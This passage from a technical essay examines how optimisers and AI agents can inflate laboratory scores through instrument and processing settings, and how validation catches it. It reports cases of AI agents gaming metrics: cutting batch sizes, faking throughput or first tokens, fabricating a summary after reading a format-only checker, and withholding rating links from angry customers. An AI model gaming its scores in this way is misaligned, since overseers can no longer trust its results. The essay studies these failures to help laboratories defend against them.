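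If an optimiser could change the exposure time, it could raise the contrast score that way too. In an image of a featureless area with only photon noise, an average of 400 photons per pixel gives a contrast of √400 / 400 = 0.05. With 100 photons the contrast is 0.10. Cutting the exposure to a quarter therefore doubles the score, although the image still contains only noise.

*Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy* (2025) applies Bayesian optimisation directly to q, searching for the values of four image-processing parameters that best locate atoms. Its reward compares the number of atoms found with an expected number and checks that their positions fit the crystal lattice. This suits a perfect crystal, but where an atom is really missing, settings that report one in the gap would score better than settings that leave it empty.

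None of this involves deceit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, likewise explains reward hacking without assuming a malicious agent. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of AI systems that surprised their makers, 16 of them newly documented accounts from the researchers involved. They attribute the exploitation of flawed objectives to learning and search in general, but consider models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, especially prone to it. Anecdotes can show how varied such behaviour is, but not how often it occurs.

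### Keeping the best of many analyses

An optimiser can inflate a result even when no setting is biased, simply by choosing among honest results. Suppose a laboratory analyses a sample n times, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation σ. The average of the results is right. The highest result exceeds the true value by, on average,

expected excess = m(n) · σ

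Here m(n) is the mean of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for n = 10 and 1.87 for n = 20. With an assay error of 5%, the best of ten results is on average 7.7% too high. The best of twenty is on average 9.3% too high, so a true yield of 80% would come out at about 87.5%.

An error of 5% is plausible for an automated laboratory. *Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems* (Schenk, Hernández-del-Valle and colleagues, 2025) cites variation of up to 3% within a single 3D printer and up to 11% between printers of the same type. These figures include real differences between the printed parts, so they are only a rough guide to the size of measurement error.

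The formula assumes independent errors, which is reasonable for separate injections but not for reanalyses of one trace. Every reanalysis shares the trace's noise, and it shares any error in the injection volume. If each pair of results has a correlation ρ, the shared part of the error shifts them all together and gives the optimiser nothing to choose between. Only the remainder is left:

expected excess = m(n) · σ · √(1 − ρ)

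The table gives the excess for an assay error of 5%.

| Results to choose from | Independent | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 9.3% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 11.5% | 5.1% |

At a correlation of 0.9, twenty reanalyses gain only 3.0%. But reanalyses are quick, so an optimiser can make up some of the loss by running more of them. At a second each, a thousand take 17 minutes and gain 5.1%, as much as the best of four separate measurements. The larger figures are probably too high for real software, because a thousand combinations of settings tend to fall into a few groups that give nearly the same result.

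Keeping only the best result for each sample changes the ranking when some samples are analysed more often than others. An optimiser tends to analyse promising samples more often. If it analyses a sample with a true yield of 76% twenty times with independent errors, the best result averages 83%, which beats a single reading of 80% from a better sample.

Measuring the winning sample again at the winning settings removes the gain that came from chance. Reanalysing the stored trace doesn't, because it returns the same number, and an optimiser that treats repeatability as a sign of quality would count the match as confirmation. Schenk and colleagues chose later experiments by the model's average prediction instead of its expected improvement over the best result so far. That kind of averaging reduces the effect of lucky readings among similar samples, but it can't remove an error that recurs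 identically every time.

Bias in the settings adds to the inflation caused by selection. The formula covers only equally valid results, but the four ways of splitting overlapping peaks differed by a factor of 3.7 on one impurity. An optimiser that tries both valid and biased settings will rank the biased ones highest.

### An experiment with a hidden reference

To measure how often a score rises without a real improvement, one needs to know the true value. Xu and colleagues could do this because they simulated their experiments, which covered three optical tasks:

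- In beam shaping, a programmable mask changes a laser beam so that it forms a target pattern of light.
- In structured-light reconstruction, a projector casts patterns onto an object, a camera records them, and software calculates the height of the surface.
- In interferometry, overlapping light beams form bright and dark fringes. Software uses the fringes to calculate the phase, the offset between the light waves.

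At each step, a language model chose an operator, which is an executable change to the experiment. Some operators took new measurements, some altered the light, and others reconstructed or analysed recorded data. The model could also combine operators or write new ones. After each step it received a performance score (corresponding to J) computed from the observations. The team separately measured physical performance (corresponding to V) by comparing the result with the correct pattern, surface or phase, and the model never received this measurement.

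Xu and colleagues counted a decision as a score increase without physical improvement when the score rose by more than its test-retest tolerance but physical performance did not rise by more than its own tolerance. The count therefore excludes small random rises in the score and includes cases where the physical result got worse.

The model received either the score alone or the score and residuals, which measure how far the observations depart from particular physical conditions. It was also given either a neutral instruction to provide the next valid operator within the remaining budget or an instruction to prioritise an immediate increase in the score. The analysis covered 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems.

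| Instruction | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Put the score first | 39.0% | 1.9% |

When the models saw only the score as feedback, nearly a quarter of their decisions raised it without improving the experiment, although nobody had told them to pursue a higher score. Telling them to do so increased the share of such decisions by 15.4 percentage points when they saw only the score and by 1.0 point when they also saw residuals. The gap between the two kinds of feedback appeared in every language model tested. It also held for all 25 combinations of stricter and looser tolerances, and for GPT-5.1 with its reasoning mode on or off.

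The rates are per decision, so they don't mean that 39% of final results were false. A useless step uses up budget, but a later step may repair it. On a larger set of 270 problems, the models with residuals reached the physical target and stayed above it in 75.8% of cases. Four other strategies, including one that used only the score, did so in 33.9% to 60.1% of cases.

### What the residuals contributed

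A residual measures how far the observations depart from one expected condition. In interferometry, it can measure how poorly the recorded fringes fit a known equation. In beam shaping, it can measure how much light lands outside the intended region. Software computes both from the observations, so a laboratory can obtain them without knowing the right answer.

In a separate control, Xu and colleagues merged all the residuals into a single number with equal weights. The score rose without physical improvement in 39.5% of decisions with the score alone, 11.6% with the merged number added, and 2.3% with the full set of residuals. Most of the benefit came from having any measure of physical violations, but a single number can hide a deterioration in one condition behind an improvement in another. If light outside the target rises by 3 units while the mismatch inside it falls by 4, the merged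 number improves by 1 even though stray light has increased.

Labels also helped the models, which used more of the budget when the team gave them the true residual values without names and in shuffled positions. Restoring the names, units and limits saved 8.6% of the full budget, and adding descriptions of the physical conditions saved another 5.3%.

Chasing the score seems to have led the models away from the best choice. At some decisions, the team copied the simulator's state and ran six candidate operators from the same point, including the one the model had chosen. In structured-light reconstruction, models that saw only the score had picked the physically best operator 2% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from picking at random. Models that saw residuals picked it 34% of the time. This audit covered only three groups of structured-light problems, so the exact percentages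 are uncertain.

Xu and colleagues gave the same residuals to a fixed rule that ranked the operators without a language model. On average, the rule's budget use differed from the language models' by no more than 1% of the full budget. This suggests that much of the gain in efficiency came from the feedback rather than the models' judgement, though the models adapted better to unfamiliar conditions.

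The three tasks differed in how easily the score could rise without a better physical result. In beam shaping, the score only partly accounted for stray light, so it could rise as light moved outside the intended region. In structured-light reconstruction, the apparent coverage of the surface could grow without more valid height measurements. The same would happen in chromatography if a laboratory scored the number of peaks found and an optimiser lowered the detection threshold into the noise. Interferometry produced fewer false gains, because a better fit to the fringes usually meant a more accurate phase. How often an optimiser exploits a score therefore depends heavily on how much of the physics the score leaves out.

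That dependence limits how far the result applies to other laboratories. Xu and colleagues knew what their scores omitted and supplied residuals for the missing conditions, so the drop from 39.0% to 1.9% shows how well good diagnostics can work when their designer knows the weak points. A chemist who doesn't suspect that two substances have different T1 values won't think to add a residual that checks for the difference.

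The models also made all these decisions in simulation. The team later transferred selected protocols to real optical instruments, but froze them first and returned no hardware residuals to the models. The hardware tests show that the protocols work on real equipment, but not how often a model would pursue a false gain there. The operators also went beyond acquisition and processing settings. A new phase mask belongs to x because it changes the light pattern, which is the product in beam shaping. The overall rates combine all these actions, so they don't measure inflation through a and q alone.

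### Gaming in software tasks

Researchers have caught AI agents gaming measurements more often in software than in laboratories, partly because anyone can rerun a program and inspect its code. The software cases are analogies for laboratory ones, since a program has no sample that a second instrument could check.

The closest example comes from Google's *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026), in which a group of AI agents worked to improve a model that picks items to recommend to users. During training, the model has to rank the right item for each user above the other items in the same batch. In one exploratory session, the agents cut the batch size from about 8,000 to about 1,000, and the metrics rose because each right item had fewer competitors. A model that ranked items at random would place the right one in the top 50 about 0.6% of the time among 8,000 candidates, and 5% of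 the time among 1,000. People noticed the smaller batch size and reversed the change. A chromatographer gets the same kind of gain in area percent by leaving small impurity peaks out of the total.

When Pan and colleagues shortened the training runs, the agents also favoured very aggressive learning rates, because these gave the largest improvement in the time available. This resembles measuring a solar cell's power output before it has stabilised. The same system produced real gains elsewhere. Its best model raised the main ranking metric by about 20%, and a test on live users found 3.77% higher user satisfaction. The user test is the better evidence of a real gain because the agents could not control that measurement.

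*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave agents two hours and one graphics processor to make a language model answer faster. The instructions prohibited tampering with the evaluation. A separate AI judge inspected all 180 runs and flagged 11 (6.1%) for violations. In one flagged run, the server reported 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second, which no real model on that hardware could produce. The run passed the accuracy check with 122 correct answers out of 500, just above the minimum of 121.6. Other agents sent a fake first token to shorten the measured delay.

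Modest cheating was harder for the judge to recognise than an implausible number like 118 million. A human audit of 50 runs found that the judge had missed one violation and flagged no run wrongly. Longer time limits led to more failed or invalid runs, including flagged ones. The freedom to change anything did not produce better results on average. The best agent made the model 8.1 times faster, while a conventional search over one program's documented options made it 11.5 times faster in the same two hours.

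In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In a customer service task, the model had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and it could raise its average rating by withholding the link from angry customers. In a data-entry task, one of the files to summarise was empty. The model could report the problem or invent a summary that would pass the automatic format check. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program, saw that it tested only the format, and made up the summary.

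The agent could read how the scoring worked, so it didn't have to find the flaw by trying many answers and watching the score, as Bayesian optimisation does. An agent with access to a laboratory's analysis code could find a flaw the same way on its first attempt.

All the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed most of the eight settings at least some of the time, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least. They also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the training raised the gaming rate by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% elsewhere, so results from coding may overstate the effect in a laboratory. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a similar comparison from another benchmark, with rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version trained further by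 reinforcement learning. It calls this suggestive evidence from a single model family.

More reasoning effort raised the gaming rate slightly overall, but results were mixed across tasks. For the two Claude models, the rate was highest or tied for highest with reasoning switched off, so a model doesn't have to plan an exploit step by step to carry it out. Letting a model abandon a task, or telling it explicitly not to exploit a particular flaw, reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it.

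Most of the models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The test settings were deliberately easy to exploit, so that weaker models could find the exploits, and some were artificial. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would inflate a yield.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that current research agents can't yet reliably find such exploits in each other's work, based on a test called HackBench. The paper also describes agents that designed difficult tests for other AI systems, and points out that an agent rewarded only for low scores could make the questions impossible. A low score could come from a hard question or a broken one, much as a high yield can come from good chemistry or a bad baseline.

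### No documented laboratory case so far

A limited search of recent preprints found no documented case of an AI agent inflating a physical laboratory result through its acquisition or processing settings. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because humans still choose the settings in most self-driving laboratories and agents have had few opportunities. An inflated yield also looks like an ordinary good result unless somebody remeasures the sample by another method, and the cases involving human analysts came to light mainly because regulators looked for them.

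Experiments with agents on real instruments show that the agents' claims need checking. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, let language models prepare the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. This instrument maps single atoms by moving a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measuring a tiny current. The agents could change instrument settings and reshape the tip, and they judged from the images whether it was ready. In one run, after the team had secretly bent the tip, the agent reported seeing the atomic lattice, and the operator rejected the claim. Nothing suggests that the agent had adjusted the settings to make the image look better, so this was a misreading of the image.

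After each experiment, Cheng and colleagues had an expert inspect the raw images instead of relying on the agents' reports. They also used software to calculate how far the lattice's peaks stood out from the background in the image's frequency spectrum. In the run they present in most detail, this measure rose from 20.7 before the agent started to 295.4 at the end. The agents were not optimising this measure, so they lacked the most obvious incentive to inflate it.

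The comparison still mixes the effect of a better tip with that of different acquisition settings. The first image used a voltage of 1,000 millivolts and a current of 10 picoamperes, and the last used 100 millivolts and 200 picoamperes. The later settings bring the tip closer to the surface, which usually makes atoms easier to see. They probably explain only a small part of the rise in score, since the starting image of another run, taken at 100 millivolts and 300 picoamperes, scored no higher than 41.6. The team would have needed an image from the damaged tip at the final settings to separate the two effects.

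## Which settings carry the most risk

A laboratory that wants to fix some settings and leave others open has to decide which ones matter most. Five questions help to sort them:

- How far can the setting move the score while the sample stays the same?
- Does the usual normalisation, such as a calibrant or an internal standard, cancel the change?
- Do analysts routinely change the setting from one sample to the next, so that one more change looks normal?
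- Does the inflated result still look plausible?
- Can someone who holds the raw data undo the change?

Any laboratory can answer the first two questions by experiment in a day or so. The answers to the other three depend on the laboratory's habits and on what it stores.

### Sweeping the settings on one sample

The test needs a stable sample and a blank. The laboratory first measures the sample about ten times at its standard settings and takes the standard deviation of the score, which is the repeatability. Blanc and colleagues recommend injecting the same solution each time, because preparing a fresh one would add an error of its own. The laboratory then moves one setting across the whole range open to the optimiser, holds the others fixed, and computes the score exactly as the optimiser would receive it. For each setting:

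sensitivity = (highest average score − lowest average score) / repeatability

The numbers in the table below are invented. The sample is a solution prepared to match a yield of 80%, and the repeatability is 0.5 percentage points. The laboratory tries five values of each setting, averages four readings at each value, and keeps the calibration factor from its standard settings throughout.

| Setting and permitted range | Yield reported for the sample | Yield reported for the blank | Sensitivity |
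|---|---|---|---|
| Detection wavelength, 250 to 270 nm | 74.0% to 90.0% | 0.2% to 0.3% | 32 |
| Baseline stiffness λ, 10³ to 10⁵ | 75.0% to 82.0% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 14 |
| Integration window, 30 to 60 s | 80.2% to 84.2% | 0.2% to 4.2% | 8 |
| Detector averaging time, 0.1 to 0.5 s | 79.7% to 80.5% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 1.6 |

Noise produces some spread even when a setting has no effect. With this design, noise alone produces a sensitivity that averages about 1.3 and exceeds 2.4 about one time in twenty, so the 1.6 for averaging time is not evidence of a problem. The laboratory can compare processing settings more cleanly because it can apply all of them to the same stored traces.

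Widening the integration window raises the scores of the sample and the blank by the same 4 points, so it is adding background. Changing the wavelength hardly changes the blank's score, so it is multiplying the product's signal. A product with a true yield of 4% would score between 3.7% and 4.5% across the wavelengths, but up to 8.2% with the widest window. The wavelength is therefore the larger risk at high yields and the window at low ones, so a laboratory should repeat the sweep on a weak sample. It should also include the strongest sample it expects, since saturation may not show up in weaker ones.

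Because the true yield here is known to be 80%, the laboratory can also calculate how much of each spread is inflation. The wavelength can add 10 points to the true yield, the window 4.2 and the baseline only 2. Most of the baseline's spread comes from flexible curves that cut into the product peak. This lowers the measured yield, so an optimiser seeking a high yield would avoid them.

The order of the readings should be random, with regular returns to the standard settings. Otherwise a fading lamp or a bleaching dye can be mistaken for the effect of whichever setting came last. Some samples, such as perovskite solar cells, also have to settle back into the same state before each scan, or the results will reflect the sample's history as well as the setting.

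Varying one setting at a time can miss settings that inflate the objective only in combination. Five settings with five values each make 3,125 combinations. Software that takes a second per analysis can run them all on a stored trace in 52 minutes, but testing as many combinations of acquisition settings, at three minutes per reading, would take six and a half days. A full search is therefore practical for processing settings, but for acquisition settings the laboratory has to pick the pairs it suspects, such as gain and exposure time.

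### How the sweep relates to gauge studies

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard test of this kind called a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study. It estimates how much of the variation in a set of readings comes from the measuring system and how much from the objects being measured. The International Association of Geoanalysts quotes a definition of repeatability conditions in which the procedure, operators, measuring system and operating conditions stay the same. Reproducibility is the agreement between readings when some of these change, which in a factory usually means a different operator.

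*Gauge R & R studies*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists an instrument's parameter levels and configurations among the things to vary. NIST adds that the operator seldom matters with automated systems, but may matter where someone must decide where a line's edge or another feature lies. The start of a peak is such a feature, so an agent that sets integration limits can affect the result as much as a human operator can.

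González-Cebrián and colleagues ran a study like this on two plate readers, with gain replacing the operator as a factor. When they corrected the readings by dividing by the gain setting, a common shortcut, gain accounted for almost 100% of the variation, which clearly showed that the normalisation had failed.

The second reader shows a weakness of dividing by repeatability. The variances that González-Cebrián and colleagues report imply these standard deviations, as a share of the concentration, after their gain correction:

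| Plate reader | Due to changing the gain | Due to repeating the reading | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% to 1.4% | 0.3% to 0.7% | 1.8 to 4.0 |
| Second | 1.3% to 2.1% | 4.2% to 6.6% | about 0.3 |

Gain moved the result by about as much on both readers, but the second reader was so noisy that gain looks harmless there when its effect is divided by the noise. An optimiser that collects many readings will average out the noise and still find the setting that reads high. A laboratory should report the spread across settings in the units of the score as well as the ratio, and take more repeats on a noisy instrument.

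A gauge study summarises the effect of a setting as a standard deviation, which suits settings that vary by accident. An optimiser instead picks the setting that gives the highest value, so the sweep uses the full gap between the highest and lowest values. With four gain settings, that gap is typically about twice the standard deviation.

Quality Magazine's *The Expanded Gage R&R Study* describes a gage R&R study that includes additional factors and tests how they interact with the parts. Interactions between a setting and a sample deserve the most attention because one setting, applied to every sample, can then change which sample ranks first. However, the number of measurements in an expanded study soon becomes unreasonable, so experimenters usually cut something, for example by using five parts instead of ten.

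### How the ranking changes with the score

The next table rates how much each setting can affect five kinds of score. It assumes that the laboratory measures its calibrant at the same settings as the sample but uses one fixed response factor for the internal standard. Raw signal means the uncorrected reading, and the last three columns use peak areas. "Large" means that ordinary choices of the setting could change the score by more than about a tenth, and "weak peaks" means that this happens mainly when the peak is small. The ratings are judgements based on the formulas and experiments in the earlier sections, not on a single comparative study.

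| Setting | Raw signal | Signal-to-noise ratio | Area percent | Ratio to internal standard | Calibrated amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, below saturation | Large | Small | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Exposure time, below saturation | Large | Large | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Gain or exposure that saturates the detector | Caps the score | Caps the score | Large | Large | Large |
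| Integration limits | None | None | Weak peaks | Weak peaks | Weak peaks |
| Leaving small peaks out of the total | None | None | Large | None | None |
| Baseline correction | None | Weak peaks | Weak peaks | Weak peaks | Weak peaks |
| Smoothing | None | Large | Small | Small | Small |
| Detection wavelength | Large | Large | Large | Large | Cancels |
| NMR repetition time | Large | Large | Large | Large | Cancels if T1 is the same |

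Gain has the largest effect on a raw signal but cancels out in a linear ratio of two signals. Saturation and a short repetition time still change the ratio because they affect the two signals by different amounts.

A signal-to-noise ratio also depends on where the software measures the noise. Krompholz and colleagues recommend measuring it on a stretch of baseline as close as possible to the peak and about 20 times a main peak's width at half height. An optimiser that could pick any stretch might find one with half the noise, which would double the score.

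Integration limits matter most for weak peaks. In the trace that Blanc and colleagues split in four ways, the main peak's area varied by only 0.2%, while the impurity's varied almost fourfold. A laboratory can use the signal-to-noise ratio to estimate which peaks are at risk. Krompholz and colleagues cite a finding that, in liquid chromatography with good separation, integration matters less than sample preparation once the ratio exceeds 100. Early in a search for a new reaction, many product peaks are likely to be below that.

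The "cancels" rating in the table applies only when the sample and calibrant are run with the same settings. If an agent chooses a new gain for each sample while the software keeps using an old calibration, the rating is "large" again. For area percent, a lower gain can also push impurities below a fixed minimum area, as a smaller injection does.

### Routine changes, plausible results and repairs

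Laboratories treat acquisition and processing settings differently. Blanc and colleagues write that acquisition settings belong in the written procedure and must stay the same between analyses. They describe the template of integration settings as a starting point that analysts may adjust after seeing the traces. An analyst may create separate versions of the template for different groups of samples in one run, a practice that the chromatography writer R. D. McDowall calls manual intervention. A changed slope limit would therefore look normal in the record of such a run, but a gain that changed halfway through would look odd. Plate readers are an exception, because experiments that span a wide range of brightness often need several gains.

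Integration results are also hard to reject as implausible. Krompholz and colleagues show how four experts integrated the same trace. The results range from counting only the main peaks to including everything above the expected baseline, and they write that none is necessarily wrong. Across a series of related traces, some experts marked a similar number of peaks each time, while others varied considerably, possibly because the samples differed in concentration. An agent whose integration varied from sample to sample would therefore be hard to distinguish from some of these experts.

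Errors of any kind are easier to spot when the objective has a natural maximum, such as 100% for a yield. Cost per gram and brightness have no such limit, so a laboratory optimising either gets less warning when something is wrong.

Whether anyone can undo a change depends partly on which records the laboratory keeps. Blanc and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's distinction between dynamic records, which a reviewer can reprocess, and static ones such as printouts, which a reviewer can only read. If a laboratory saves only the final yields, no one can undo even its processing choices.

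Acquisition errors vary more in how easily they can be repaired. An auditor can correct a wrong gain with a calibration model and can measure an NMR tube again, but clipping is harder to repair. If a chromatographic peak is clipped, an auditor can estimate the missing top by fitting a bell curve to the unclipped sides, but the estimate is only as good as the assumed shape. A clipped plate-reader value is a single number, so an auditor can conclude only that the true signal was at least that high.

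### An overall order

The settings below run from highest to lowest risk. This order is a judgement and applies to a laboratory that scores yields by area percent, an internal standard or a calibrant, and lets an agent choose settings for each sample.

1. Integration limits, baseline correction and the choice of which peaks to count. They can multiply a weak result, they cost almost nothing to try, and analysts adjust them so often that one more adjustment attracts no notice.
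2. NMR repetition time, detection wavelength and the voltage scan of a solar cell. They can distort strong results as well as weak ones, and a ratio doesn't protect against them. They rank second because each trial needs a new measurement and because a written method normally fixes them.
3. Gain or exposure that saturates the detector. The error can be very large and is the hardest to repair, but it requires strong signals, and software can usually flag it.
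4. Gain and exposure below saturation. A calibrant or reference measured at the same settings removes nearly all of the effect.
5. Smoothing, which barely changes a peak's area.

Processing choices rank first when an agent makes them during the search, mainly because the optimiser uses each inflated yield to choose later experiments. A laboratory that stores every trace can reprocess them all with one method and get comparable yields. But after a hundred syntheses in the wrong region, correcting those yields doesn't supply results for the samples the optimiser skipped. If only the final table of results matters, reprocessing is enough, and the laboratory should perhaps worry more about clipping, which it can't reverse.

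The argument for that order is much weaker if the agent receives the traces only after the last experiment. Saturation should then come first, particularly where the measurement uses up the sample. The order also depends on what the laboratory rewards. Gain and exposure move from fourth place to first if it rewards raw brightness, and smoothing moves from last place to first if it rewards signal-to-noise ratio.

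## How inflation differs from legitimate method optimisation

Laboratories have to tune even the riskiest settings, because a bad value can spoil the measurement. The wrong slope limit makes software cut away half of a weak peak, and too short an exposure lets noise hide a faint signal. Good tuning makes a measurement more accurate, more precise or more sensitive, and may well raise the score too. The drug industry has detailed rules for showing that a tuned method works.

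### What validation tests

The rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns technical requirements between drug regulators. ICH Q14 covers developing a method. It encourages a laboratory to write down first what the method must measure and how well, and to vary the settings slightly on purpose to see whether the results hold. ICH Q2(R2) covers validation, the evidence that the finished method does its job. The main properties are:

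- Accuracy is how close the score J comes to the true value V, tested on material of known content.
- Precision is how much J scatters when the laboratory repeats the measurement, including with freshly prepared samples and on other days.
- Specificity is whether J responds only to the substance of interest. A blank should read close to zero.
- Range is the span of amounts over which the method has adequate accuracy, precision and specificity. A method validated for yields of 50% to 100% may be useless at 4%.

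A common design for accuracy uses nine measurements, three at each of three concentrations. If the sample contains many other substances, the laboratory can add a known amount of the one it wants to measure and calculate the recovery:

recovery = 100% × (amount found after adding − amount found before) / amount added

If a sample reads 10 micrograms, and 20.8 after the chemist adds another 10, the recovery is 10.8/10, or 108%. Because recovery is calculated from the difference between the two readings, it reveals errors that grow with the amount but misses constant ones. In the earlier chromatography example, an unsubtracted baseline added 3.8 percentage points to every yield, so 4% read as 7.8%. Adding product worth 40 points would raise the reading to 47.8%, giving a recovery of 100% even though the method nearly doubles this sample's reported yield. A blank would expose the error by reading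 3.8%.

### Tuning that doesn't reward a higher result

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an HPLC Analytical Method Based on Large Language Models*, used a language model to help design a chromatographic method for an eczema wash made from seven herbs. The model proposed five sets of conditions. The team tried three on the instrument, kept one, and adjusted its solvent gradient three times until seven marker compounds came out separately. They judged the conditions by separation, peak shape and running time, so settings that only made a compound appear more abundant had no advantage. People did most of the fine-tuning. With a cruder prompt, the model had mistaken one compound for a flavonoid and recommended the wrong detection wavelength.

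Six injections of one solution varied by less than 2%, and six separately prepared solutions by less than 3%. Average recoveries ranged from 93% to 109%, which Guo and colleagues considered satisfactory. But recoveries of the compound osthole were 108.2%, 108.5% and 107.6% at the three levels, so the method measures it precisely but about 8% too high. It measures imperatorin 5% to 7% too low. If the same errors apply to the original extract, the ratio of osthole to imperatorin is about 15% too high.

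The error does little harm when a laboratory compares batches using only this method, because every batch shares it. But an optimiser can exploit any error that validation permits. If it is rewarded for the ratio and free to choose among validated methods, it could raise the ratio by 15% by switching to this method from one with perfect recoveries.

Tuning a chromatograph can change either the measurement or the sample, depending on what the chromatograph is used for. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Chromatographic Process Design and Optimization Platform Powered by Large Language Models*, used one to purify ginkgo extract. Their flow rates and times are part of the sample conditions x because they change the material collected. The team optimised the process on ten batches of raw material and kept three others for validation, which guards against choosing conditions that suit only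 the first ten.

Slautin, Liu and colleagues separated the two kinds of tuning within a single search. In *Measurements with noise* (Slautin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), software mapped how strongly the surface of a lead titanate crystal deforms under a voltage, choosing both where to measure next and for how long. The statistical model of the crystal's response ignores the measurement time t. A separate reward sets the time:

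reward = −a · t² − b · noise, with noise = A₁ / √t + A₀

The first term penalises long measurements. Without it, the software would usually choose the longest time available. With the values from the team's simulations (a = 0.1, b = 2, A₁ = 2, A₀ = 0.1), the reward is highest at t = 2.5. The formula does not include the size of the crystal's response, so the software gets no extra reward for choosing a time that makes the crystal look more responsive.

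On the real crystal, the software settled on 0.41 seconds after 11 steps. The resulting profile had the same shape as one from a separate scan, but the two techniques differ too much to compare absolute values. An error that multiplied every reading by the same factor would therefore have gone undetected. The design also assumes that the property doesn't depend on measurement time, which is false for a dye that bleaches or a detector that saturates.

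Microscope tuning shows why the choice of reward matters. In scanning probe microscopy, a fine tip crosses each line of a surface in both directions, and the two height profiles agree if the tip follows the surface well. *Machine Learning-Based Reward-Driven Tuning of Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Liu, Proksch and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier rewards based only on this agreement usually led to rapid damage to the probe and sample. A likely reason is that pressing harder makes the tip follow the surface more closely. The team instead combined four measures of scan quality into one reward and tested it on a simulator with a known surface before using it on real samples.

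Another approach is to tune on a material whose structure is known. Narasimha, Hus and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous convergence of STM control parameters using Bayesian Optimization*, adjusted the voltage and current of a scanning tunnelling microscope on graphene, a sheet of carbon atoms in a hexagonal lattice. Their score was the average strength of the six peaks that this lattice produces in the image's frequency spectrum. Some searches that explored too little settled on false maxima, and some had still not converged after about 100 images. Exploring for ten images and then concentrating on the best region worked better. *Automated and Autonomous Experiment in Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2021) makes the general point that microscope tuning can often rely on calibration samples and the probe's behaviour, without specific knowledge of the sample under study.

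IPO, a tool for metabolomics (the study of the small molecules in living things), applies a similar idea to processing settings. It adjusts the settings of peak-finding software, where simply counting peaks would reward a detection threshold set low enough to pick up noise. IPO instead looks for each peak's isotope partner. Because of carbon-13, a molecule with 20 carbon atoms has a second peak, one mass unit heavier and about 22% as strong. In simplified form:

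score = (peaks with a partner)² / (peaks strong enough to show a partner)

If 200 of 700 peaks have isotope partners, the score is 57. Settings that add 500 false peaks without partners raise the peak count by 71% but lower the score to 33. Checking for partners confirms that a peak comes from a carbon compound, but not that the compound came from the sample, because a contaminant in the solvent also has isotope partners.

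### Four tests and what can pass them

These examples and the validation rules suggest four tests for a change of settings:

1. The laboratory judges the method on materials whose answer it knows.
2. It freezes the method before it compares samples.
3. It applies the method equally to all samples, blanks and controls.
4. It records the change and the reason for it.

The test on known materials comes closest to the definition of inflation because it compares J with V directly. If a laboratory is making a new compound and has no pure standard, it can compare its result with one from a second method that works on a different principle, though this is weaker evidence. An inflated result can pass the test on known materials if the material is too easy to measure. For example, a clean, concentrated standard won't reveal a baseline setting that doubles weak peaks.

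Freezing the method stops an optimiser from choosing settings by their effect on each sample's score. Processing settings don't always need to be frozen, since a laboratory that stores its traces can choose one method at the end and reprocess everything. But if it tries several methods and keeps the one that gives its preferred sample the best score, the comparison is biased even though every sample was processed identically. Freezing also preserves any error already in the method, as it did at KVK-Tech, and it doesn't keep the instrument itself constant. Narasimha and colleagues found that image quality changed at fixed settings as the microscope's tip changed.

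The same rule must select the settings for every sample, but the settings themselves can differ, because peaks of different sizes need different slope limits. Applying the rule to blanks matters most, because they expose an error that raises every sample equally. Equal settings can still have unequal effects, for example when two products recover at different speeds between NMR pulses.

A correction can be right whether or not it is recorded, but other people need the record to tell it from inflation. The record has to include rejected attempts, because the best of twenty equally valid results looks like any other result when reported alone. Blanc and colleagues report that the FDA expects drug makers to keep all results from reprocessed data, with the integration parameters and a justification. An inflated result can still be accepted if its justification sounds plausible, and a language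 model can produce a plausible justification for almost any integration limit.

A result can pass all four tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose the laboratory checks the 2-second repetition time from the earlier NMR example with a compound that recovers as slowly as the internal standard. The check would give the right answer. The laboratory could then freeze the setting, apply it to every tube and record that it saves time, but a true yield of 30% would still come out as 79%. The protection therefore depends mostly on how closely the known material resembles the samples in the properties that the setting affects.

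### Three hard cases

Many plate readers can automatically set the gain so that the brightest well just fits the detector's range. The gain then differs between plates, and one very bright well lowers the raw readings of every other well on its plate. Automatic gain is legitimate if the laboratory keeps the rule fixed and either reads known standards at the same gain or corrects for gain with a tested model. It becomes inflation if the score is raw brightness, or if an agent may override the rule when the readings are unfavourable.

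Some instruments need such a rule. The microscope in *Multitask Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2026) switches between two imaging modes during a run, and at each switch the software retunes the probe and sets its feedback gain, which controls how strongly the tip reacts to changes in height. A single frozen value could leave one of the modes badly tuned. The system in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) searches for feedback gains with a genetic algorithm, which produces new settings from the best earlier ones. The search runs for 15 generations of three candidates each and scores them with an index of image similarity. A laboratory could freeze this search procedure as a rule, but should also check the images on a calibration sample, because two similar images can both be wrong.

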